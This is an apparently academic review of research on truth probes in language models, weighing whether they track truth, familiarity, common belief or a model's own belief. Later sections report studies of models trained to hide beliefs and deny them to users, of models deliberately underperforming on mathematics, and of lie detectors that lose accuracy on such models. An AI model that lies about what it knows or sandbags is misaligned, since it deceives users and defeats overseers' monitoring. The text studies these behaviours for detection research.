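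Part of the confusion comes from the word "plausible", which *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) uses to mean true in the real world. The paper tested models on short logical arguments, including some whose conclusions follow from their premises but are false, such as "Some dogs are cats". Without step-by-step reasoning, Qwen2.5-32B recognised all the valid arguments with true conclusions but only 61% of those with false ones. In the two main models, the directions for "true" and "valid" had an average cosine similarity of 0.53 to 0.64, and adding either direction changed the models' answers about the other property. This is good evidence that models mix up truth and validity, but it has little bearing on whether truth probes detect plausibility in the ordinary sense, because the plausible statements in the experiment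 were the true ones.

### Familiar and invented subjects

Familiarity of the subject can't explain the city results either, because Marks and Tegmark wrote one true and one false statement about each city. Familiarity could still affect a probe's scores when some subjects are well known and others are not.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad took up the extreme case of subjects that no model has met. They argue that placing true and false at opposite ends of one axis assumes that, for any statement φ,

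support for φ = 1 − support for not-φ

Both names in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" are invented, so a model should have little support for either the statement or its negation, and the equation fails.

Researchers tested 16 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. To let ordinary truth probes abstain, they used held-out examples to set how clear a score had to be before it counted as true or false. The probes still often confidently classified statements about invented subjects as true or false. A high or low score from such a probe therefore doesn't show that the model has any information about the subject.

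"The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models" introduces a probe, sAwMIL, that examines every token and learns separate directions for true, false and neither. It performed better than the other probes tested, including on topics outside its training data. The paper also measures the effective rank of the true and false directions, which is 1 if they lie on one line and 2 if they are at right angles. The rank was 1.93, and the paper concludes that models do not encode truth and falsehood as opposites.

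That conclusion doesn't follow, because each direction also has to separate its own class from the invented statements. Suppose the average true statement is at (1, 0), the average false one at (−1, 0) and the average invented one at (0, −3). True and false are exact opposites here, and the second number records familiarity. A difference-of-means direction for "true against the rest" is

(1, 0) − (−0.5, −1.5) = (1.5, 1.5)

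and the one for "false against the rest" is (−1.5, 1.5). These are at right angles, so their effective rank is 2. The measurement fits a model with one truth axis and a separate familiarity signal just as well as it fits a model with no truth axis. Either way, a single score leaves out something that the activations contain.

In *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) compared statements about invented subjects with statements about famous fictional ones, such as Bikini Bottom, the home of the cartoon character SpongeBob. They trained the sAwMIL probe to separate true statements from everything else, then retrained it with one other group relabelled as true and counted the true statements it no longer classified as true. As a control, they relabelled random numbers with the same overall distribution as the activations.

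| Topic | Invented subjects relabelled | Fictional subjects relabelled | Random numbers relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 2.1% | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| Medicines | 4.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Word meanings | 32.7% | 4.1% | 2.6% |

Dies and colleagues describe these changes as retracted beliefs and conclude that familiarity makes a model's beliefs stable. But only the probe's labels changed, not the model. For cities, invented statements changed the probe little more than random numbers did. The 32.7% for word meanings partly reflects the size of the relabelled group, since the dataset has about 3,500 invented statements and about 2,500 true ones. The medicines result is more convincing because the invented and fictional groups are closer in size (1,000 and 804).

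In a second experiment, Dies and colleagues tested the models' behaviour by placing 100 invented or fictional statements before a question about a true statement. For cities, the models stopped accepting 36.3% of the true statements after the invented statements and 26.1% after the fictional ones. The gaps for medicines and word meanings were about 3 percentage points, so the effect of familiarity on answers is consistent but often small.

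Dies and colleagues found that activations for invented statements, such as those about Staakess, were close to those for factual statements, while fictional statements, such as those about Bikini Bottom, formed a separate group. If truth directions mainly measured familiarity, the fictional statements should have been closer to the factual ones than the invented statements were. The measure compared activations one number at a time, so it could have missed a familiarity signal spread over many numbers. The result still counts against the idea that true statements differ from the rest mainly in familiarity.

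Familiarity better explains probes that look for mistakes in a model's own answers. Models make many mistakes about unfamiliar subjects, which a familiarity signal would catch. Cheang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, separated these errors from those caused by a strong but misleading association with a familiar subject. Answering "Sydney" when asked for Australia's capital would be an error of the second kind. On such errors, detectors that read Llama's internal states had AUROCs of only about 0.48 to 0.69. Cheang and colleagues conclude that the detectors mainly pick up whether the model is recalling information about the subject.

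*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) reports that Polish language models come to recognise a person or place long before they have reliable facts about it, which is a reason to distinguish familiarity from truth. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) accordingly treats a similar internal signal as familiarity, not truth. Anyone relying on a probe that confuses the two would trust a model most about famous subjects, including those that people are often wrong about.

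### Which accounts survive, and where

Wording can't explain directions in middle and later layers that work on both affirmative and negated statements. It could still explain results in early layers, where Poulis and colleagues' probes ranked negated statements almost exactly backwards, as a probe for wording or close association would. Studies that use only affirmative statements can't rule out wording or close association at any layer.

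Error detectors could still plausibly be measuring how familiar the model is with a subject, because their test questions range from well-known subjects to obscure ones. To rule this out, researchers need true and false answers about the same subjects, including wrong answers that the model strongly associates with those subjects.

Plausibility is harder to rule out, because "Cairo is not in Peru" describes a plausible situation, so a plausibility probe would pass the negation tests. If "plausible" means only that this kind of thing usually happens, plausibility can't separate one ordinary city location from another. A narrower definition, that a situation fits everything the model has learned about Cairo in particular, would account for the city results. But the model learned about Cairo from what people have written, so for well-known facts, plausibility in this narrow sense gives the same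 answers as common belief.

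## The case for common belief

A truth probe could do well in all the usual tests by detecting whether a claim is widely accepted, even if the model had no separate representation of truth. Language models learn from what people have written, and writers usually repeat widely accepted claims more often than they deny them, so a model can predict text better by keeping track of what people accept. Researchers test probes on statements that nobody disputes, so the labels also record what people accept.

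### What the labels teach a probe

A probe may learn any property that matches its labels, and researchers have to leave disputed claims out of the training data to be sure the labels are right. Levinstein and Herrmann's examples include "France is hexagonal" and the claim that a higher minimum wage would increase unemployment. But people want truth probes mainly for unsettled claims, and the training data contain none of these.

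Levinstein and Herrmann compare the problem to an image classifier that has seen cows only on grass and camels only on sand. It may learn to recognise the ground instead of the animal, and then mistake a cow on a beach for a camel. Adding pictures of cows on sand would fix this. For truth probes, the fix depends on what the probe might have learned instead of truth. The table lists some of the alternatives Levinstein and Herrmann suggest, with statements that would show whether a probe had learned them.

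| What the probe might detect | Statements that would expose it |
|---|---|
| True and free of negation | True statements containing "not" |
| True and in the style of Wikipedia | True statements in slang |
| True and easy to verify online | True facts that no website mentions |
| True and socially acceptable to assert | True but offensive remarks |
| True and commonly believed | Truths that most people reject |
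| True or believed by most Westerners | Falsehoods that most Westerners accept |
| True or asserted in textbooks | Textbook errors |
| Accepted by the scientific community | Errors that scientists still accept |

Writing a true statement in slang takes only a little care. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) similarly notes that negations are easy to add to a dataset, while other properties that coincide with truth will be harder to remove. The last four rows are the hardest because the researcher has to know something that the public, the textbook or the scientists have got wrong.

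Mistakes in the labels can also favor a probe for common belief over a probe for truth. Azaria and Mitchell's data include the statement that humans have five senses, which is a common belief but not strictly true. If the statement is labeled "true", a probe for common belief is scored as correct and a probe for truth as incorrect. With enough labels like this, the common-belief probe would score higher overall.

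One of Marks and Tegmark's test sets depends on agreement even more directly. It contains 4,450 statements that an earlier language model wrote and human labellers judged. Marks and Tegmark kept only the statements the labellers agreed on, so agreement decided both which statements stayed in the test and which answers counted as correct. The labellers knew that platypuses are venomous, so the set includes some surprising facts. But wherever the labellers shared a misconception, a probe scores better by matching it.

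### What probe researchers concede

Researchers who build truth probes mostly accept this point. Marks and Tegmark say they don't try to separate truth from common belief or from what educated people believe.

Bao and colleagues suspect that accepted belief and truth overlap, which they attribute to models learning by imitating human writing. They ask how such probes would perform on an AI system more capable than people. If that system discovered something that people reject, a probe for accepted belief would mark the discovery as false. Schouten and colleagues also acknowledge that a model's apparent beliefs are hard to separate from commonly held ones, but consider their results useful either way.

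Newer tests still do not separate truth from common belief. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* checks whether probes follow likelihood, a character's beliefs or compliance with instructions instead of truth. It introduces a probe with a perfect AUROC on all three checks in Llama 3.3 70B. But the checks use questions such as "What is 7+6?", where the true answer is also the commonly accepted one, so a probe for common belief could have gotten the same scores. The paper predicts that researchers will find more confounders.

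### Public opinion, expert opinion and written text

To separate truth from public opinion, a researcher needs statements that are certainly true or false and that most people get wrong. Popular misconceptions qualify because experts have already settled them.

Expert consensus has no such higher authority to correct it. To label a statement "false, but accepted by experts", a researcher needs better evidence than the experts have, and evidence that strong will usually have persuaded the experts too. New discoveries only partly solve this problem. If a discovery overturns a consensus after a model's training data end, a probe may score the new finding as false simply because the model was not trained on it. The test would work only if the model could have inferred the finding from older evidence.

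The majority view in texts can also differ from the majority view among people. Writers often mention a misconception to correct it, so most texts on a subject may contradict what most people think. A model trained on those texts could reject a popular misconception just by following the majority of them. To rule this out, researchers would have to count how many relevant texts endorse or reject the misconception, as well as survey the public.

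### A two-by-two test

The clearest test of whether a probe tracks truth or common belief would use statements in which the two vary independently. Geography provides matched statements of this kind, such as claims about which of two cities is farther west. Reno, Nevada, is west of Los Angeles, but many people assume the opposite because most of Nevada is east of California. The test would need many more pairs of cities and a survey to confirm what people believe about them. The probe should be trained only on undisputed facts, so that the labels do not favour either explanation.

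| If the probe detects... | Seattle is west of Chicago (true, believed) | Reno is west of Los Angeles (true, not believed) | Reno is east of Los Angeles (false, believed) | Seattle is east of Chicago (false, not believed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | High | High | Low | Low |
| Public opinion | High | Low | High | Low |
| True and commonly believed | High | Low | Low | Low |
| True or commonly believed | High | High | High | Low |
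| Expert opinion | High | High | Low | Low |

The two Reno columns matter most because, on those kinds of statements alone, a perfect truth probe would have an AUROC of 1 and a perfect public-opinion probe would have an AUROC of 0. This test can't separate truth from expert opinion, since their rows are identical.

Real probes may give mixed results. Call the average scores in the four columns a, b, c and d, from left to right. The effects of truth and belief are then

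truth effect = [(a − c) + (b − d)] / 2

belief effect = [(a − b) + (c − d)] / 2

If the averages are 4, 2, −1 and −3, the truth effect is 5 and the belief effect is 2. Such a probe would respond mainly to truth but also favour popular claims. Common belief raises the average score by 2 for both true and false statements, as we'd expect if the probe combined two separate signals.

But the truth and belief effects alone can be misleading. Both are 2 if a probe's average score is 2 for statements that are true and commonly believed, 0 for statements that are only one of these, and −2 for statements that are neither. Both are also 2 if the average is 3 for statements that are true and commonly believed and −1 for every other group. The second pattern suggests that the probe responds to the combination of truth and common belief, not to a sum of two separate signals.

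A mixed average could also come from the model's own mistakes. If the model shares the popular misconception about 30 of 100 city pairs, a probe that tracks the model's opinion will get those 30 wrong and the other 70 right. The averages would then suggest an effect of common belief, even though the probe tracks only the model's opinion. Researchers would therefore need to look at the probe's result on each pair and ask the model about that pair.

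### Probes tested on misconceptions

Few published experiments come close to this test. The best-known source of misconceptions is TruthfulQA, a set of questions that can lead people, and models trained on their writing, to repeat common falsehoods. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) trained a linear probe on each attention head (a part of a layer that moves information between tokens) to separate TruthfulQA's true answers from its false ones. The probes on many heads did no better than chance. Where a probe worked, a second one at right angles to it could still beat chance, so the true and false answers differed in more than one way.

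Some of those differences may have nothing to do with truth. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, classified answers from a recent version of TruthfulQA using only six surface features, such as length, hedging and the number of negations. The classifier was right 68.9% of the time without access to the questions. The number of negations was the most useful feature, and accuracy fell to 62.5% without it. The link between negation and truth is partly unavoidable, since the true answer to a question about a misconception is often "No".

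They then wrote 131 new questions on the same misconception topics and reversed the cues, so that the true answers were short positive assertions and the false ones were longer, hedged and negative. They trained classifiers on the internal representations of nine models, using either all 790 pairs from TruthfulQA or 476 pairs chosen to make the surface cues nearly useless. A second set of 131 questions covered neutral facts in natural wording. These are the results for five of the models and for the surface features alone:

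| Representations | Reversed cues, all pairs | Reversed cues, cleaned pairs | Neutral facts, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 26.7% | 45.0% | 63.4% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 43.5% | 58.0% | 61.1% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 42.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 58.8% | 63.4% | 66.4% |
| ModernBERT | 61.8% | 73.3% | 53.4% |
| Surface features only | 0% | 0% | 59.5% |

Surface cues explain much of Llama's 26.7% score, which could otherwise suggest that the classifier preferred popular falsehoods. Cleaning the training data raised the score to 45.0%, while training on random sets of 476 pairs left it at about 24%. With 131 questions, guessing would usually produce a score between about 41% and 59%. After cleaning, four of the nine models scored above that range and the other five fell within it. A probe that reliably chose the popular answer would have scored near zero if the false answers were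 the popular ones.

These results show that some models' representations contain information that helps separate truth from misconception. They don't show what an ordinary truth probe detects, because a classifier trained on TruthfulQA's labels learns to reject popular falsehoods. A more informative experiment would train a probe on undisputed statements, such as Marks and Tegmark's, and test it on misconceptions with balanced wording.

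### When the consensus has changed

Sturgeon and colleagues came closer to the two-by-two design, but used past beliefs instead of present ones. They trained their probe on Marks and Tegmark's statements. Statements that are true today scored +0.41 on average if people also accepted them in a historical figure's time. False statements averaged −1.10 if people had accepted them then and −0.97 if people had rejected them, so past acceptance did not raise the scores of false statements. True statements that people had accepted scored 0.24 higher than those they had rejected, but the difference was not statistically significant and the topics were not matched.

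A separate probe distinguished false statements that people had once accepted from other false statements with 95.2% accuracy, so the model did have information about past acceptance. That probe's direction was almost exactly at right angles to the truth direction. This is good evidence that the truth probe was not detecting past acceptance.

However, this experiment cannot separate truth from current expert consensus. Sturgeon and colleagues had another model write the statements, and the instructions for the once-accepted falsehoods defined "false" by modern scientific and historical consensus.

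Researchers can also change what the training text asserts. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained models on documents that presented false facts as true, then applied truth probes. On statements built from 40 multiple-choice questions, the probe results strongly favoured the implanted falsehoods. The effect was smaller in chat transcripts, where the probes also made errors on the original model.

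The probes responded to something the model had learned from text, not to what the public actually believes, since training a model on invented documents doesn't change anyone's mind. The model may have come to believe the claims in those documents, or it may have come to represent them as commonly believed, because a document that states something as fact usually implies that others would agree.

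The same technique could separate these possibilities. Researchers could invent a scientific field, write documents in which every expert accepts a claim that the reported measurements contradict, and train the model on them. A probe for expert opinion should then score the claim as true, while a probe for the model's assessment of the evidence should score it as false. The model would still have to rely on the documents for the measurements.

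### Truths that nobody has an opinion about

Arithmetic seems to avoid the problem, because hardly anyone has an opinion on whether 48,317 × 926 is 44,741,542 (it is). A probe that sorted such statements correctly couldn't be detecting an existing opinion. Marks and Tegmark's number comparisons are a less extreme example. Their 45 numbers give 45 × 44 = 1,980 statements of the form "x is larger than y", and few people have considered most of them. If the model only stores how many people accept each claim, it is hard to explain why probes trained on these comparisons also work on Spanish vocabulary.

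A defender of the common-belief account could answer that people believe things they have never thought about. For example, anyone would agree at once that eighty-one is larger than fifty-four. For the multiplication, the defender has to appeal to what people would accept after working it out. People who calculate correctly would accept the correct answer, so for arithmetic this version of common belief coincides with truth.

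Results from arithmetic are weaker evidence about other subjects. A model can calculate a product, but it has to learn from text what a Spanish word means or who invented the power loom. The same direction could represent calculated answers in arithmetic and the accepted view in history, so a probe that works on new sums might still classify a historical myth as true.

Testing probes on new combinations of familiar facts has a similar limit. Bao and colleagues trained probes on single statements and tested them on pairs joined by "and" or "or", most of which nobody would have considered before. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probes ranked these pairs better than chance on every topic. But if everyone accepts both parts of an "and" statement, everyone who thinks about it will accept the whole, so truth and common belief still coincide.

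A more useful test would combine agreed facts into a conclusion that most people reject. Any atlas puts Reno at about 119.8° west and Los Angeles at about 118.2° west, so Reno is further west. Researchers could choose less famous pairs of cities whose comparison appears nowhere in the training text. If a probe trained on undisputed facts got these right, neither public opinion nor the majority of texts could explain its success. Expert opinion still could, because any geographer who looked up the coordinates would agree.

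## The case for the model's own belief

According to the model-belief account, truth probes detect the model's own assessment of a claim, which can be wrong. If a model has wrongly learned that Reno is east of Los Angeles, for example, a probe that scores this claim as true may be working correctly, though it would be mistaken if its target were truth. The model's belief is also the more useful target for lie detection, because a model that repeats an error it has learned isn't lying, while one that gives the same answer after working out the correct one may be.

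The account is hard to test because, whenever a probe gives a wrong answer, defenders of the account can say that the probe correctly detected a false belief. They therefore need evidence about the model's beliefs beyond the probe's score.

### Why information isn't enough

Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a forecaster who is paid for accurately predicting whether stock prices will rise or fall. The forecaster's only source is an uncle who is always wrong, so the forecaster reverses every tip and is always right. These forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's advice but contradict his beliefs, and the uncle keeps buying stocks according to his own predictions.

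Training a probe gives each number in an activation whatever weight best predicts the labels, regardless of how, or whether, the model uses that number. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that activations can contain information left over from earlier processing that later computation never accesses.

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes a long philosophical tradition that explains representation in terms of carrying information, as smoke carries information about fire and a thermometer about temperature. If representation were only this, a successful probe would be strong evidence of it. Belief must require something else, because smoke carries information about fire without believing that there is a fire.

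In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) proposes three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent a property. Grammar provides a simple example, since a model should assign "are" a higher probability than "is" after "People".

- **Information:** the pattern carries information about the property. Here, it differs between singular and plural subjects.
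- **Use:** the model uses the pattern to perform its task. If a researcher changes the pattern from plural to singular, "is" should become more probable.
- **Misrepresentation:** the pattern can be wrong. The model might mark "People" as singular and continue with "is".

Levinstein and Herrmann suggest that a representation of truth that meets these conditions could count as belief. The forecaster's reversed tips carry information, but they fail the second condition because the uncle doesn't act on them.

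*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects Harding's misrepresentation condition and objects that the other conditions apply only relative to a particular task, which makes claims about representation less general. Dropping the misrepresentation condition matters little for truth probes, because anything that marks statements as true or false can mark some of them wrongly. The objection about tasks matters more. When Marks and Tegmark shifted activations along a truth direction, they measured the effect on the model's TRUE or FALSE verdicts. This shows that the model uses the direction to give verdicts, but not that it uses the direction to write a travel guide or plan a route.

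*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise says that probing has a general problem, because it relies on what information a model contains rather than how the model uses it, and that interventions can partly make up for this.

### Four standards for belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for deciding whether an internal representation is belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

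Accuracy requires that the beliefs a probe reads from a model be mostly true on subjects the model ought to know, such as the capital of France. Beliefs can be false, but we attribute them to a model to explain why it performs so well, and mostly false beliefs wouldn't explain that. Herrmann and Levinstein also draw on the philosopher Donald Davidson's principle of charity. To interpret someone who speaks an unknown language, we have to start by assuming that the speaker is right about obvious matters, such as whether it is raining. Otherwise we couldn't connect the speaker's words to the world.

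They considered requiring a model's beliefs to be reasonable instead of true, because researchers control the training data and could fill it with falsehoods, which would make false beliefs reasonable. They chose accuracy because it is easier to test, but accept that reasonableness might suit models trained on artificial data.

Coherence has two parts. The first is consistency, so a method should give "the cup is to the right of the dog" the same score as "the dog is to the left of the cup". The second is that the method should work on combinations of statements. If it can read a model's belief about "Paris is in France" and about "Proust was a French author", it should also work when "and" joins them. Coherence alone can't identify belief, because many other properties are coherent too, as the experiments with contrast-consistent search showed.

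Uniformity requires one method of reading beliefs to work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. This requirement is partly practical, because if the direction for truth reversed between subjects, a researcher who didn't already know the answers in a new subject couldn't tell which end meant "true". Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model might track truth piecemeal, and would then have beliefs in some sense but no single representation of them. A failure of uniformity is therefore weak evidence that a model has no beliefs.

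Use requires the representation to affect the model's output in the way a belief would. If researchers push the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, the model should do worse on tasks that depend on this fact. This is harder to check than whether a model uses a representation of grammar, because beliefs affect behaviour only in combination with goals. A model that aims to inform and one that aims to deceive would both benefit from true beliefs but would write very different things.

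Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested language models against all four standards. They trained linear probes, with controls, on the models' activations and on the outputs of single attention heads, then steered activations along the probes' directions.

| Standard | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Strong in large models |
| Use | Steering reliably changed the models' behaviour |
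| Coherence | Moderate |
| Uniformity | Consistent across subjects after training on diverse data |

The results were particularly encouraging for single attention heads. The clearest shortfall is in coherence, which matters because researchers can't tell which score reflects the model's belief if a probe gives conflicting scores to related statements.

The result for uniformity is also weaker than it looks because, as with affirmative and negated statements, a probe trained on several subjects can find a compromise direction that works on all of them even if the model has a separate signal for each. Success on subjects absent from the training data would be stronger evidence.

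### Why a probe's score is not a degree of belief

Levinstein and Herrmann point out that training penalizes the probe, but not the model, for inaccurate probabilities. The probe therefore turns the information in the activations into whatever numbers best fit the labels, so an output of 0.8 doesn't necessarily mean that the model is 80% confident.

Suppose that a group of training statements all produce the same activation, and that a fraction q of them are true. With the logistic regression loss, the average penalty for an output of p is

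−[ q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p) ]

which is smallest when p = q. If 80 of 100 such statements are true, a sufficiently flexible probe learns to output 0.8. If the researcher then adds 60 false statements with the same activation, only 80 of 160 are true, and the retrained probe outputs 0.5. The model is identical in both cases, so at least one of these outputs must misstate its confidence.

With people, researchers can get around this problem by paying for accuracy. Under a rule called the Brier score, a person announces a probability x and receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the event happens and 1 − x² dollars if it doesn't. Someone who is 70% confident expects to earn

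0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.51 = $0.79

by announcing 0.7, but only $0.70 by announcing 1. Honesty always gives the highest expected payment. Herrmann and Levinstein note that a language model can't receive the money and may have no use for it, so the method doesn't carry over.

Levinstein and Herrmann suggest training probes on statements labeled with their chance of being true, instead of simply as true or false. A prompt could describe an urn with six yellow balls and four purple ones, and the label for "The ball drawn is purple" would be 0.4. This would show whether activations contain graded probabilities. Researchers would still have to show that the model uses them, since a probe trained on these labels could have the same problem as the forecaster.

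### When a probe contradicts the output

Early studies found that probes were often more accurate than the models' own answers, which led some researchers to suggest that models "know" a statement is false while asserting it. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, examined this gap in two models that are small by current standards, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. They compared the answer to which a model gave the highest probability with the answer that a linear probe favoured. These are the accuracies for GPT-J:

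| Questions | Model's answers | Probe | Weighted average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| General yes-no questions (BoolQ) | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| Science exams (SciQ) | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| True and false claims (CREAK) | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

A hidden belief would be the natural explanation if the probe were confidently right while the output was confidently wrong. Liu and colleagues call this pattern "deception", without implying any intent, and found a significant number of cases only on the CREAK dataset, where the probe also made many errors. Most disagreements were of other kinds. Often the model was confidently wrong while the probe was unsure. In other cases, the probe did better on some questions and the model's answers did better on others.

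The last column of the table is also evidence against treating the probe as a direct reading of what the model knows. On the science questions, combining the two methods raised accuracy by almost two points, so the model's answers reflected information that the probe had missed.

Part of the probe's advantage came from its labelled training examples, which the model had not received. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, its own answers became more accurate than the original model's probe on two of the three datasets. A disagreement between a probe and the model's output is therefore weak evidence of a hidden belief unless something else shows that the model has one.

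### Giving a model a false belief

A more direct approach is to try to change a model's beliefs and see what else changes. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum and colleagues tried to implant 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. Some concerned recent events, while others contradicted basic science, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They compared three methods:

- a system prompt, chosen as the most effective of 20 that another model wrote to be as convincing as possible
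- an edit to the specific weights that link a subject to a fact
- further training on 40,000 artificial documents that treat the claim as true, mixed with as many ordinary web pages

The first test checked whether the model applied a claim without being reminded of it. For example, a model trained on documents that said cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F might have to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's spending on equipment maintenance. Both the prompt and the training generally made the model's work consistent with the false claim, but the weight edits mostly did not.

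Next, they challenged the models on the claims. They told the model that its training had included something false and asked it to answer from first principles. They also had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. Models that had been given the claim only in a prompt often gave it up, while trained models usually defended it, except for some of the most implausible claims. Longer reasoning made little difference in a separate test on Qwen3-32B, a model designed to reason before it answers.

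Standard truth probes did not reveal this difference. They favoured most of the prompted falsehoods, as they did those implanted by training. A probe can therefore give the same result for a claim that the model will soon abandon and one that it will defend.

Slocum and colleagues may go too far in concluding that prompted models never really believed the claims. A person who has read a claim in one document might reasonably act on it and then drop it after hearing good objections. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that a model may update its beliefs temporarily within a conversation, and their four standards don't require beliefs to be stable over time. The experiment shows that models hold prompted claims less firmly, but whether those claims count as beliefs depends on how much stability belief requires.

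*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tested a way to make models believe claims in their prompts more firmly. Models were trained on 200 to 500 documents per claim, each paired with a prompt that stated the claim. This worked better than prompting the original model, but the beliefs still gave way when challenged over several turns, and they were weaker than those of models trained on 10,000 documents about one claim.

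Even training on documents could produce inconsistent results. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but correctly called it false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. We can't tell from either answer alone what the model believed about gravity, and by the coherence standard it may have had no single belief about it.

Slocum and colleagues then looked for any direction that could separate implanted falsehoods from genuine knowledge. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in Llama 3.1 8B, and also used 20 subjects on which the model had received no extra training. They trained each linear probe on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one. The probes detected most of the falsehoods, but missed all the ones about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

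This doesn't prove that the model disbelieved the claims the probes detected. The implanted true claims kept the probes from succeeding just by recognising artificial documents, but the documents could still have affected the model in other ways. For instance, the documents contained more words for surprise than ordinary web pages, and one probe responded partly to how normal a text seemed. A model could fully accept a claim and still represent it as surprising.

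### Models with hidden beliefs

Researchers can also train a model to deny something it believes and check whether a probe detects the lie. This test works only if the model still holds the belief after training. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, note that a model trained to call the sky green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It might instead have come to believe the claim or learned the answer as a reflex. They surveyed seven families of models that researchers had trained to behave deceptively, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly hiding. A detector that finds no lie in such a model may therefore be correct.

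They therefore trained 13 models of their own from two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen. These models write out their reasoning before they answer. One of them treats the user as female. When asked to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, it reasons that the user is a woman and uses the feminine form "allée". When the user asks about this directly, it writes in its reasoning that it knows the user's gender but denies this in its answer.

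Cooney and colleagues kept only responses whose written reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief. The models had learned from examples of such reasoning and might have been imitating it, so the team also wrote new tasks on which the belief would matter without being mentioned. Among models with a belief about the user's gender, the older Qwen version acted on it in 60% of cases and the newer one in 78%. Models trained to underperform on mathematics in English reasoned about doing so on 94% of new problems, including some disguised as interview puzzles. This is reasonably good evidence of belief by the standard of use, because the same information affects tasks that look quite different.

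They then tested two probes on the models' activations. The Apollo probe is trained on statements preceded by instructions to be honest or deceptive. The Did-You-Lie probe uses the activation where the model answers a follow-up question about whether it lied. A third detector uses only the probabilities of the model's yes-no answers to 50 unrelated questions. The table gives median balanced accuracy for models that lied because of a prompt and for the models trained to hide a belief. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies detected and the share of honest answers accepted, so guessing scores 0.5.

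| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Both probes lost a lot of accuracy but still had an AUROC of 0.75. Much of the Apollo probe's drop therefore comes from its cutoff, which Cooney and colleagues had set to flag 1% of ordinary responses.

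The causes also differ between the probes. The Apollo probe was already close to chance when the original models were instructed in writing to hide the user's gender, so it seems to detect this kind of lie badly whether the lie comes from instructions or training. The Did-You-Lie probe reached 0.85 with those instructions, which suggests that the extra training made the lies harder for it to detect.

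Another language model, which read the written reasoning as well as the answers, achieved a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained models. But the selection of responses favoured it, because Cooney and colleagues kept only those whose reasoning revealed the belief. They acknowledge that this approach is circular. Researchers must detect a hidden belief in some other way to show that the model has it, so the test cannot include beliefs that leave no detectable trace.

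Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what models believe. That conclusion is sound, but the models may still represent these beliefs internally, because the detectors test for signs of lying rather than for belief in a particular claim. A more direct test would apply a truth probe to "The user is female" in the model that treats its user as female.

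### Can a text predictor have beliefs?

Some researchers reject the idea that language models have beliefs. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender and colleagues argued that a language model combines sequences of words according to probability, without reference to meaning. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Shanahan argued that a basic language model only predicts which words will follow others, so its internal mechanisms can't be sensitive to truth. On this view, a model may contain knowledge as an encyclopedia does, but saying that it "knows" something is a figure of speech, like saying that Wikipedia "knows" where Burundi is.

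Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this argument confuses a system's goal with its means. An investor may care only about profit but still needs beliefs about companies to earn it. Similarly, keeping track of what is true may help a model predict text. Ravfogel and colleagues showed that this can happen by building a one-layer model that developed a truth signal from prediction alone.

The encyclopedia comparison also leaves out that a model can use the information it contains. A model trained on a false baking temperature applied it in code for an oven and in bakery budgets, whereas Wikipedia doesn't use its article about Burundi to plan a journey.

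This reply shows that text predictors could have beliefs, not that they do. Levinstein and Herrmann cite evolutionary models in which some environments favour creatures without beliefs, and simple associations might also be enough for much of what a language model does. They regard whether language models have beliefs as a largely empirical question.

They also leave open whether a model's useful internal states are about the world. To predict a series of coin tosses, we might estimate the coin's bias, which we can't observe directly. A language model may similarly rely on hidden quantities to predict text, and researchers would have to find out what these quantities describe. One might record where Reno is, or only what people write about Reno, and evidence that the model uses it isn't enough to determine which.

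Researchers also disagree about whether to look for a model's beliefs in its internal states or in its behaviour. Herrmann and Levinstein study internal states because a model's behaviour consists almost entirely of text. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that methods based on internal states are too fragile and that behaviour should be the foundation. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, work from behaviour by having models choose between pairs of options and asking which attribute mattered most. The implanted claims support the case for behaviour, since debate revealed a difference that standard probes had missed. But a few direct questions wouldn't be enough, because Cooney and colleagues' models deny beliefs that guide their other answers.

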